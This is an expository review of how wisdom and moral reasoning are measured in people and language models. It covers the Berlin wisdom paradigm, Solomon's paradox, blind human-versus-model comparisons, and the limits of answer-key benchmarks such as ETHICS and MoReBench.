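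Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone found in 1983 that scores also depend on politics. They asked students to complete the test once as themselves and once as a political radical would. Right-wing and moderate students got higher scores when they answered as a radical. This suggests they understood the supposedly more advanced considerations but didn't rank them first. Rest's group replied that the scores still predict things that political views alone do not. Both findings can be true, but a conservative who doubts that rights outweigh social order can fairly object to a test that treats her view as less developed.

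### The Berlin wisdom paradigm

In the 1980s, Paul Baltes and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin began to study wisdom as expert knowledge about life. They asked people to think aloud about short problems. In one, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and participants say what she should consider and do.

Raters scored the transcripts from 1 to 7 on five criteria: knowledge of facts about life, knowledge of how to deal with its problems, awareness of how a person's age and circumstances matter, acceptance that people's values differ, and recognition of uncertainty. Each rater learned to apply only one criterion, and each criterion usually had two raters. The reliability of their ratings was roughly 0.7 to 0.9, depending on the criterion.

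A person who simply said that marrying at 15 is wrong got a low score, while one who said it is usually a bad idea, but asked whether the girl was dying, had lost her parents or lived in another culture, got a high one. The high scorer noticed more features of the case, which is close to what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom. But a campaigner against child marriage may have considered all of these possibilities and still think that none of them makes it acceptable. She could do well on knowledge but lose marks for her attitude to other people's values. Someone had to decide which values should be open to doubt, even though Baltes and his colleagues did not mean that all values are equally acceptable.

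The Berlin researchers also tested people whom others had nominated as wise. The nominees did about as well as clinical psychologists, who had scored higher than people in other professions. This is some evidence that the test measures what people ordinarily call wisdom, though it depends on the nominators being able to recognise wisdom. The clinical psychologists' scores are weaker evidence, because psychologists designed the test. *The Wisdom in Virtue* (Huynh, Oakes and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2003 study by Ute Kunzmann and Baltes, which found that people with more of the wisdom-related knowledge that the test measures cared more about their own personal growth and about the well-being of others.

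### Wise reasoning and the common wisdom model

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, studies how people reason about conflicts. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues asked people to read about disputes in a foreign country and say how these might develop. Trained coders scored the answers for features such as intellectual humility, attention to different viewpoints and search for compromise. Outside experts, including clergy, counsellors and wisdom researchers, also rated some of the answers, and their ratings broadly matched the coders' scores.

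Later studies often use the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which Justin Brienza and colleagues developed. People recall a particular conflict and rate themselves on 21 statements, such as whether they put themselves in the other person's shoes or looked at the conflict as an outsider would. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) report that scores two years apart correlated at 0.48, and that the scale's correlations with other wisdom measures were between 0.19 and 0.39. The scale therefore shares only about 4% to 15% of its variation with each of the others (the square of the correlation), so a person who scores high on one measure may score about average on another.

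*Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) cites studies that link wise reasoning with well-being, satisfaction with relationships and a longer life. These links don't show that people with high scores make better decisions. For example, a doctor who stands up to the director may do the right thing and be less happy as a result.

In 2020, Grossmann and other wisdom researchers proposed a common wisdom model to bring the rival definitions together. It defines wisdom as "morally-grounded excellence in social-cognitive processing", as quoted in PsyPost's *Longitudinal study examines the effects of adversity on wise reasoning* (2022). Excellence here means adapting to context, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and considering and integrating different perspectives. The moral grounding consists of balancing one's own interests with others', pursuing the truth, and being oriented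 towards shared humanity.

The model covers Aristotle's point that skill without decent aims is only cleverness, but it isn't a ready-made way to score a decision. Ruth and Daniel are both strangers to the doctor, so she can recognise their shared humanity and set aside her own interests and still not know which of them should get the kidney.

### Reasoning about other people's problems

King Solomon was famous for his advice to others but managed his own life badly. Grossmann and Kross gave the name "Solomon's paradox" to the idea that people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own.

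In their first experiment, 104 students in relationships imagined either that their own partner had confessed to having sex with a close friend, or that their best friend was in this situation. The students then rated how important it was to get more information and to look for a compromise, and how much they had considered other people's perspectives. They also described how the relationship might develop. Judges who did not know which version a student had read counted the different outcomes each student described, about three on average.

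Students who thought about a friend's relationship scored about 1.15 standard deviations higher. If one student from each group were picked at random, the one who thought about a friend would have the higher score about 79% of the time.

In the second experiment, some students thought about their own problem using their own name and words like "she" instead of "I". The gap between their scores and those of students who thought about a friend was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, with 469 adults and a story about betrayal by a friend or relative, found a smaller gap, which third-person thinking again reduced. The claim in the paper's title that this technique "eliminates" the gap is too strong, because when Grossmann and Kross combined the two experiments, the remaining gap was 0.15 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.98 to 1.28.

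Aristotle thought young people lack the experience that practical wisdom requires. But in the third experiment, people aged 60 to 80 scored no higher than people aged 20 to 40. Older people did better in Grossmann's 2010 study, but that study used conflicts between strangers.

Later studies mostly asked people to recall a real conflict, either their own or a friend's. The table shows the reported share of the variation in each study's scores that was explained by whose problem it was. The figures for Grossmann and Kross's second and third experiments leave out people who thought about their own problem in the third person.

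| Study | Participants | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Grossmann and Kross, first experiment | 104 students | 25% |
| Grossmann and Kross, second experiment | 120 students | 12% |
| Grossmann and Kross, third experiment | 469 adults | 5% |
| Huynh and colleagues, first study | 267 students | 5% |
| Huynh and colleagues, second study | 356 adults | 1% (not significant) |
| Xu and colleagues | 399 adults | 3% |
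| Cheng and colleagues, first study | 469 Chinese and American adults | 1% |
| Cheng and colleagues, second study | 378 Chinese and American adults | 1% |
| Cheng and colleagues, third study, neutral mood | 162 Chinese adults | 0.1% (not significant) |

The effect is probably real but much smaller than the first experiment suggested. Lin and colleagues combined 20 samples from six papers and found an average gap of 0.32 standard deviations. With a gap that size, the person thinking about a friend would score higher about 59% of the time. The gap was 0.48 in samples of under 100 people and 0.22 in larger ones, a common sign that small studies with weak results have gone unpublished. The researchers did not test for this because they had too few papers. The paper also contains mistakes, such as an uncertainty range in its summary that does not include the estimate.

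Frank and MacDonald (2018) checked the calculations in the second experiment by Grossmann and Kross. At first they could not reproduce the wisdom scores from the published data, but a colleague reproduced all the reported results using the original researchers' code. The check makes a calculation error unlikely, but it did not test the findings on new participants.

The later studies also measure something slightly different. *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2022), like the studies by Huynh's and Cheng's teams, asked people how useful each wise strategy would be for resolving the conflict. Someone may rate seeing the other side as useful and then not try to do it. In the second study by Huynh and colleagues, everyone answered about their own conflict before a friend's, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

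The reason for the gap is unclear. The usual explanation is that people are less caught up in a friend's problem and so can take a broader view. Grossmann and Kross connect this with construal level theory, which links psychological distance to more abstract thinking. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of 20 studies of that theory failed to replicate when repeated with larger samples. This weakens one possible explanation of Solomon's paradox, though the audit did not test the paradox itself.

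Cheng and colleagues suggest that the gap may be smaller in China, where a close friend's troubles may feel more like one's own. In their first study, the gap on a five-point scale was 0.05 points among Chinese participants and 0.16 among Americans, but the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

Huynh and colleagues' findings were closer to Aristotle's view that practical wisdom and virtue belong together. In their first study, people who said they wanted to live up to their ideals and contribute to others rated wise strategies as about equally useful for their own conflicts and their friends'. The second study seemed to confirm this, but the result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected an error.

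Even a real gap doesn't show that people reason badly about their own problems. People know more about their own relationship than about a friend's, so they have good reason to want less extra information. Someone who is sure that she would leave an unfaithful partner will also list fewer outcomes. If the same reasoning suits both cases, people are making a mistake in at least one of them, but the mistake might be recommending compromise to their friends too quickly.

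The kidney decision is about other people, so the doctor should have some distance from it. She loses some of that distance when the director calls and her own career is at stake. Asking herself what she would advise a colleague to do is easy and might help.

### Whose idea of wisdom the tests measure

The regress applies to all of these measures, because somebody has to decide which answers count as wise. In the second experiment by Grossmann and Kross, students scored higher if they agreed that a person whose partner had been unfaithful should generally put the relationship's well-being above their own interests. Many thoughtful people would disagree. In the third experiment, the researchers also dropped a question about how certain people were of their answers, because responses to it did not correlate well with responses to the other questions. That is normal practice when building a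 scale, but if doubting one's own answers is part of wisdom, dropping the question made the scale more consistent but left out part of wisdom.

Researchers can check their criteria against the opinions of clergy, counsellors or people with a reputation for wisdom. This is better than relying only on their own opinion, but someone still has to judge whose opinions to trust. The common wisdom model has the same limitation, because it relies on agreement among people who study wisdom, and studying wisdom may not make them good at recognising it.

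Culture also makes wisdom harder to measure. Grossmann (2023) acknowledges that the meaning of a psychological characteristic can depend on a culture's norms. Chinese participants scored higher than Americans in the first two studies by Cheng and colleagues, but the researchers warn against reading much into this because some parts of the scale did not work the same way in both countries.

The measures are still useful where their criteria are hard to dispute. Almost everyone would agree that a doctor should consider how the decision looks to Daniel as well as to Ruth, and a hospital can check whether the doctor did. Other criteria do not suit this case. Looking for a compromise is often sensible in a quarrel between friends, but two patients cannot share one kidney. Two doctors could also get the same high score and choose different patients, and the hospital would still need someone wise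 to judge which doctor had weighed the patients' claims correctly.

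## What blind comparisons of human and machine moral reasoning show

Researchers who compare the moral reasoning of people and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually ask members of the public to judge it rather than looking for someone wise. In the kidney case, the doctor might write a page explaining her choice and a language model might write another. Raters would read both pages without knowing where they came from and say which was better. Researchers hide the source because many people rate moral advice lower when they think a machine wrote it.

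### The moral Turing test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether people who question it in writing can tell it from a human. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a moral version, in which the questions are about ethics. A machine could fail this test by answering too well, so they also proposed a comparative version in which judges say whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

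In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran modified forms of both tests with 286 American adults. Participants read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or was not wrong. Half of the acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and half only broke a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, an undergraduate wrote one passage and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, wrote the other. The researchers picked the best student passages from 68 undergraduates' answers but used GPT-4's first answer to each question.

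Participants first compared the passages on ten qualities, without being told that a machine had written any of them. On average, they agreed with GPT-4's passage in about two more pairs out of ten than with the student's, and found it more intelligent in about three more. They also rated GPT-4's passages more rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, but not more compassionate. Before they were told, only seven participants guessed that a machine had written some of the passages.

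The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They were correct about 71% of the time, ranging from 58% to 82% across the ten pairs. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test and failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their quality. But 70% of participants said the passages differed in word choice, and 70% said they differed in length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' passages.

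The questions were also easy. The student and GPT-4 both condemned the robbery, but the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4 wrote about the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Participants were mostly comparing two explanations of a verdict that few people would dispute, so their responses are poor evidence of how well either writer would handle a choice between Ruth and Daniel.

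### A language model against a newspaper ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, on harder questions and against a stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Appiah answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to the technology site The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but no more nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be cautious about such results because the column's questions are so difficult.

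GPT-4o may already have seen some of these columns in its training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas the newspaper published after the release of their model, GPT-4. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. Their raters were 100 members of the public, 69 business students and 17 ethics experts (academics and clergy).

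Some raters scored single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's average was 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Others saw both pieces of advice and chose GPT-4's as the more useful one 57% of the time. The public chose it 60% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the business students 51%, but only the public's preference was statistically significant by itself. Readers may find advice useful because it is practical or tactful, even when it recommends the wrong thing.

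In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly divided 642 people into three groups to measure how much the source of advice affects people's preferences. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said 72.6% of the time that they would rather get advice from a human expert. The second group saw both pieces of advice, correctly labelled, and preferred Appiah's 53.2% of the time. The third group saw them without labels and preferred his 46.3% of the time. The drop from 72.6% is hard to interpret because the first group said whom they wanted advice from, while the other two said which advice was more useful. The seven-point difference between labelled and unlabelled advice is better evidence that knowing the source changes which advice people prefer.

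### Five abilities, on published and new cases

Kilov and colleagues broke moral reasoning into parts. They gave a series of short cases to people and to six language models, and asked raters who had done better at each of five things:

1. identifying the morally relevant features of the case
2. deciding how much each feature matters, by dividing 100 points among them
3. giving reasons why each feature matters
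4. combining the reasons into a conclusion about what to do
5. saying what further information would help.

The first experiment used 12 cases from earlier research, including Heinz and the overpriced drug. The human answers came from 22 members of the public, who each answered three cases. Another 590 people assessed the answers. Each saw pairs of answers to five of the cases and chose the better answer in each pair on each ability. The questions used the word "participant" for every author, human or model.

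Kilov and colleagues suspected that published cases are too easy. The models may have been trained on them, the case writers had already left out most irrelevant detail, and words such as "steal" and "lie" point to the moral issue. For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o rewrite them, removing morally loaded language and adding irrelevant detail. A moral philosopher then chose the best 12.

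In one of the new cases, Ethan, a volunteer at a cat rescue, visits a family that wants to adopt a cat. The weather is warm, and a train passes. The three children are thin, their clothes have holes, and they try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw. She tells him not to mention it to anyone else. The question is what, if anything, he should do next. The case includes no mention of neglect, so to answer well, a respondent has to notice that the children may need help.

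Another 22 members of the public answered the new cases, as did 12 professional philosophers with expertise in moral philosophy. This time there were 586 assessors.

### From pairwise choices to scores

The researchers turned the assessors' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. It gives each system (a language model or a group of people) a score β for each ability. The probability that an assessor prefers system *i* to system *j* is then

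P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Lay people's score is set at zero. In the first experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so assessors would prefer its answer to the lay answer about 58% of the time. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.17, so GPT-4o should beat it about 54% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the respondents can be ranked in a single order, so it would fit badly if assessors tended to prefer GPT-4o to DeepSeek, DeepSeek to lay people, and lay people to GPT-4o.

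The table shows the scores for identifying relevant features as win rates against lay people. A dash means no statistically significant difference.

| Answers from | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Philosophers | not tested | – |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five abilities. GPT-4o did significantly better on four, all except drawing a conclusion. Three models did better at weighing features, but only GPT-4o did better at giving reasons and only Llama at drawing a conclusion. On the new cases, Claude and Gemini also did worse than lay people at weighing features. No model differed significantly from lay people at giving reasons or drawing conclusions. Gemini still did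 better at saying what other information would help.

The differences are modest. Even Claude's answers, which did worst at identifying relevant features in the new cases, would beat a lay person's answer about four times in ten. DeepSeek's shortfall on that ability is especially uncertain. The second experiment compared seven systems with lay people on five abilities, and one or two of those 35 comparisons would probably pass the usual test of significance even if there were no real differences.

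It is also unclear why the models did worse. The new cases were unfamiliar, used more neutral language and contained more clutter, and any of these changes could have caused the drop. Because the models were scored relative to lay people, their scores would also have fallen if the second group of lay people wrote better answers than the first, even if the models' own answers were just as good as before. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had rewritten the new cases.

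All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, although the study appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. Other comparisons published in 2026 used older models. Meincke and colleagues collected their ratings of GPT-4 in 2023, and Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, used two models from the GPT-3.5 family. These results are therefore weak evidence of how current models would do on the same cases.

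### Rater agreement and the choice of human answers

Kilov and colleagues report that, on average, 72% of assessors in the first experiment and 73% in the second sided with the majority on which of two answers was better. These percentages make agreement seem stronger than it was, because a majority always includes at least half of the raters. If eight assessors chose by tossing coins, about five would choose the same answer on average, compared with about six at 73% agreement. The assessors were clearly not choosing at random, but they often disagreed.

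In the first experiment, each case had four to six lay answers, and the researchers entered only the best one, judged by how substantial and persuasive its reasons were. They used the first of each model's five answers because those answers were much alike. The models that beat lay people on the published cases therefore beat the best of several lay answers, which makes their success more impressive. For the same reason, the new cases do not show that Claude is worse than an average person at identifying what matters.

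This selection also makes it harder to compare philosophers with lay people. Each new case had three philosophers' answers, from which the researchers again chose the best. If there were about five lay answers per case, as in the first experiment, lay people had more chances to produce a good one. If all the answers are equally varied and the researchers always spot the best, the best of five is on average about 0.3 standard deviations better than the best of three. That difference could cancel out a small average advantage for the philosophers.

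The researchers also used their own moral judgement to select the answers. They looked for philosophical sophistication and depth in the philosophers' answers, but the assessors may have cared more about whether the advice was clear.

### Why philosophers scored no better than lay people

Assessors rated the philosophers about the same as lay people on all five abilities, although Kilov and colleagues had expected the philosophers to do better. The philosophers had the highest score of all in drawing conclusions, but that score of 0.10 means a win rate of about 52% against lay people, which is too close to an even split to count as a difference.

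Perhaps philosophers reason no better than other people about everyday cases. Most adults have had years of practice with secrets, debts and difficult relatives, and a doctorate in ethics may add little to that. Alternatively, the philosophers may have reasoned better in ways the assessors did not notice or value. This would be an example of the credentials problem, since the assessors were lay people too.

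The experiment can't tell us which explanation is right. Let *b* be the share of cases in which the philosopher's answer really is better, and let *a* be how often assessors pick the better answer. Philosophers should then win a share of comparisons equal to

*w* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Philosophers would win 50% of the comparisons if their answer were better in half of the cases and assessors picked the better answer 80% of the time. They would also win 50% if their answer were better in 90% of cases but assessors were right only half the time. The researchers can observe how often philosophers win, but they would need an independent check on the answers to find out how often the philosopher's answer is better or how often assessors pick the better one.

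Agreement among the assessors doesn't settle the matter either. If most of them prefer plain, friendly advice, and philosophers write it no more often than lay people do, the assessors will often agree and philosophers will still win about half the time.

Meincke and colleagues' expert raters chose GPT-4's advice slightly more often than Appiah's. If only experts can recognise expert advice, they should have preferred Appiah's, so this is slight evidence against that idea. But only 11 experts made this choice, and the result is compatible with a true preference for GPT-4 of anywhere from about 34% to 75%. The experts may also have been no better than lay people at judging advice.

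The same assessors rated the philosophers and the models, so anyone who blames them for the philosophers' result has to be more cautious about the models' results too. But the assessors may judge some of the five abilities more reliably than others. An assessor who had not thought about the children in Ethan's case can see that they matter as soon as one of the answers mentions them. She will find it harder to tell whether giving the children 60 points out of 100 is better than giving them 40. The finding that three models overlooked relevant features therefore deserves more trust than the rankings for weighing them.

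### Style, length and persuasiveness

High ratings for a model could also reflect how it writes. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, machine-written messages averaged 237 words and human-written ones 200, and the machine-written messages had a larger share of long words. Raters may take length for thoroughness and formal vocabulary for intelligence. GPT-4's largest advantages over the undergraduates were in intelligence, rationality and agreement, with none in compassion. That pattern would be expected if polished writing impressed the participants, but better reasoning could also produce it.

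*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes GPT-4's high ratings to style. Aharoni and colleagues had already limited the length of GPT-4's answers, corrected grammar in both sets and removed phrases such as "in my opinion", but they deliberately left some difference in length to keep the answers natural. They also point out that style and content are hard to separate, because people use a writer's word choice to work out what she means.

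GPT-4 did about as well as Appiah even when Meincke and colleagues had it imitate his style, so unfamiliar polish probably doesn't fully explain the result. But a model that copies how Appiah writes may also copy how he organises an argument, and so borrow some of his reasoning.

Style can reveal whether a person or a machine wrote an answer. Garcia and colleagues had 153 people judge answers from humans and two models, both to moral dilemmas and to questions with no moral stakes, and paid them for each source they identified correctly. Participants were right 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. They agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not they were right. Length, typos and words such as "I" influenced their guesses, and seem to have affected agreement only by changing who they thought had written the answer. Even so, on dilemmas like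 the footbridge case, participants agreed more with the newer model's answers than with human ones.

A test is not fully blind if raters know some answers come from a machine. Aharoni and colleagues dealt with this by collecting the quality ratings before mentioning machines.

Good style is sometimes part of good advice. A clear explanation helps a worried relative, and a hospital could reasonably prefer a consultant who gives one. But, as with rival experts, a skilled writer could argue equally well for Ruth or for Daniel.

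Raters who see only one answer to each question also can't tell whether the writer would give the same answer to a reworded version. PsyPost describes a study in which language models had a stronger bias towards inaction than people did, and a systematic yes–no bias that people did not have. Maier, one of the researchers, warned that models are good at "giving answers that superficially appear compelling", which does not make their advice sounder. A model could argue persuasively that Ethan should report what he saw and, when the question is reversed, argue just as persuasively that he should keep quiet.

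### What a better panel of raters would need

Researchers could start by testing the raters. Suppose one answer about Ruth and Daniel mentions that a clerk lost Ruth's referral, and another, equally long and fluent, leaves this out. Raters who prefer the incomplete answer half the time are probably not noticing the omission. With enough planted faults, such as missing facts, contradictions and misread ages, researchers could estimate how often raters pick the better answer when almost everyone would agree which is better.

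Researchers could also separate style from content by having models rewrite the human answers, or people rewrite the models' answers, as Kilov and colleagues suggest. A full test would give raters four texts for each case, with the human's reasons and the model's reasons each written in both styles. If ratings depended on the style rather than the reasons, high scores for models would be weak evidence of good reasoning. Researchers would have to check that the rewriting had not added or removed reasons.

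The panel would also need to be larger and more varied. About 650 independent choices are needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true preference of 55.5% from an even split, but Meincke and colleagues' experts gave only 110 responses across both parts of the study. Most of Kilov and colleagues' assessors lived in the United States, Canada or Britain, so their agreement may partly reflect shared customs. If experts and lay people from several countries preferred the same answers after the styles were matched, the result would be harder to attribute to one group's taste.

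Planted faults would help researchers exclude careless raters, but a rater could catch every fault and still give waiting time too much weight. Choosing experts instead would bring back the credentials problem.

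## What is measured when machines are scored against human answers

Blind ratings need a new panel of people for every model. It is cheaper to collect human answers once and count how often each model matches them. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test the ethical competence of language models. Of these, 52 (75%) compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the answers of experts or of people paid to label cases online. A high score on such a test means that the model usually gave the same answers as those people. How well the score measures the model's accuracy depends on how often they were right and whether the model shares their mistakes.

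### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose a test has yes/no questions, each with one right answer, and an answer key made from human answers is right on 80% of them. A model is right on 90%, and its mistakes are independent of the key's. It agrees with the key when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72%) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%), so it scores 74%. A second model that copies the key scores 100%, although it is right on only 80% of the questions.

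| Model | How often it is right | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 80% |
| Good judge, independent mistakes | 90% | 74% |
| As good as the key, independent mistakes | 80% | 68% |
| Copies the key, with random slips on 5% of questions | 77% | 95% |
| Copies the key | 80% | 100% |

Among models whose mistakes are independent of those in the answer key, the more accurate ones still score higher. When some models share the key's mistakes, the scores no longer reliably rank models by accuracy, and a researcher who sees only the scores will prefer either of the copying models to the perfect judge.

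The model that scores 74% gives a different answer from the key on 26 questions in every 100, and the model's answer is correct on 18 of those and the key's on 8. More than two-thirds of the answers marked wrong are therefore mistakes in the key, but the researcher can't tell which without judging the questions again.

When a model and the answer key agree on a yes/no question, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracy can differ by no more than the share of questions on which they disagree. If the key is right 80% of the time and a model agrees with it 95% of the time, the model is right between 75% and 85% of the time. If the model always agrees with the key, it is also right 80% of the time. A higher score therefore leaves less room for the model to be better or worse than the people who wrote the key, and no score on such a test can show that it judges better than they do.

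### Where the labels come from

The best-known answer key of this kind is ETHICS, a dataset that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). It contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. For everyday morality, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to write pairs of short scenarios, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. They took longer scenarios from the discussion site Reddit, and they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. Several workers then relabelled each example, and the researchers threw out examples with low agreement.

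The labels assume ordinary circumstances. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, though a firefighter might do it to save someone. Some labels explicitly depend on what people think. In the justice part, for example, a justification counts as reasonable if the workers could easily imagine an ordinary reasonable person giving it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the task as predicting "widespread moral judgments", which fairly describes the labels, at least for the English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain who supplied them.

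Throwing out disputed examples removes independent mistakes but keeps shared ones. Workers in ancient Athens would have agreed that a man may own slaves, so that label would have been kept. Suppose five workers label each example, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the researchers keep only the examples on which all five agree, fewer than one label in 10,000 will be wrong. But suppose all five share a mistaken belief about 2% of the examples. All of those are kept, while about 40% of the others are dropped, so the shared mistakes grow from 2% of the collection to about 3.3%.

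Snoswell and colleagues point out that combining people's answers can also produce an answer key that contradicts itself. Suppose a man failed to drive his friend to hospital, and three workers agree that he acted wrongly if and only if he had really promised to and had no good excuse. The first thinks he promised and had no good excuse. The second thinks he promised but had a good excuse. The third thinks he had no good excuse but never really promised. By majority vote, he promised, he had no good excuse, and he did nothing wrong. At least one of those labels is mistaken, but a model has to reproduce all three to get full marks.

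Researchers have used such labels for training as well as testing. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, presented Delphi, a model that learned to judge everyday situations from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of people's judgements. This training rewards a model for predicting what people said, even when they were wrong, so it pushes the model towards the copying rows of the table. A model can also end up in those rows by accident. According to Snoswell and colleagues, 66 of the 69 papers used fixed sets of questions, and newer models may have been trained on the published ones.

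### A "superhuman" score that rewording broke

In *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (2022), Josh Albrecht and colleagues gave part of ETHICS to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. With a new way of prompting, it matched the labels more often than people did. But the researchers could change its answers by rewording the scenarios. When asked to explain their reasoning, models often gave alarming justifications of unethical acts.

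A model can outscore the average person against human labels by predicting the majority answer, because the answer key records what most labellers chose and individual people often differ from the majority. If people split 70 to 30 on a question, a person picked at random matches the majority 70% of the time, while a model that always predicts the majority view matches it every time, whether or not the majority is right.

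Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues explain in *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, a later post on the website of Albrecht's company, Imbue, that they had deliberately reworded harmless scenarios to sound bad and harmful ones to sound fine. The larger GPT models were more confident in their wrong answers than the smaller ones. But human evaluators also had a high error rate on the same scenarios, often because they misread them or made different cultural assumptions.

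An evaluator who misreads a scenario has made a mistake by any standard, but when an evaluator disagrees with the labellers because of different cultural assumptions, the labellers may be the ones who are wrong. Since the scoring counts both as errors, the human error rate partly measures how far the evaluators' background differed from the labellers'.

GPT-4 later got most of the reworded scenarios right, though it answered that it was safe to poke someone in the eye when the eye was described as an inch to the right of the bridge of the nose. GPT-3's failures are therefore poor evidence about newer models, but they are still good evidence about the test, because GPT-3 had the same weakness when it got its superhuman score. Researchers who also check whether rewording changes a model's answers get evidence of error that does not depend on the labels.

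### The same verdict on different grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons behind people's and models' answers. The researchers chose 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, and had three people relabel each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of items. The researchers call the majority label a pragmatic comparison point, not moral ground truth.

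For three of the five parts, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list. In one item, a driver is asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth and answers, "No because I stole this car." All the people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the items about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also mentioned promise-keeping much less often than people did.

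The difference could matter in a new case. Suppose the driver says, "No, because I borrowed this car." Anyone who rejected the first excuse as irrelevant will reject this one too, but someone who rejected it because stealing is wrong no longer has that reason and might accept the new excuse. The study did not include variations like this, so it doesn't show whether the models would get them wrong. The researchers also warn that the reasons a model states may not have produced its answer. None of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey had checked whether they did, although 33 asked models for justifications.

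People also disagreed with each other about reasons. Annotators could choose several moral principles for each everyday wrong. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both parties chose by the number at least one of them chose. The average overlap was 42% between two people and 35% between a person and a model. For the principles behind judgements of excuses, the figures were 27% and 24%. Machidon and colleagues are right that matching verdicts can be based on different reasons, but much of the difference they found also exists between people.

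Some disagreements about verdicts are hard to blame on the models. In one example, a man says he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable, but the three leading models did not, which counted against them in the scoring. Yet many people would think that a customer who has paid for his truck owes the seller no publicity. The annotators came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, and a different five might have given the same answer as the models.

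### Scoring an answer with a rubric

An examiner who marks reasons can list what a good answer should contain and check for each point, without deciding whether Ruth or Daniel should get the kidney. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, does this for 1,000 cases. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. In others, an AI system has to act and must decide, for example, whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

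The researchers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates. These experts wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria for each case, 23,018 criteria in total, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them against each other, reasons clearly, helps the person find a way forward, and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental).

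An answer handles a positive criterion correctly by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding it. Its score, as the researchers describe the scale, is

score = 100 × (total weight of the criteria it handles correctly) / (total weight of all criteria),

ignoring minus signs. Suppose the rubric for the kidney case has four criteria: mentioning Ruth's years on dialysis (+3), considering how many years Daniel would gain (+2), saying what further information would help (+2), and advising the doctor to falsify a file (−3). An answer that does the first two things, forgets the third and avoids the fourth scores 8 out of 10, or 80. It gets the same score whichever patient it recommends.

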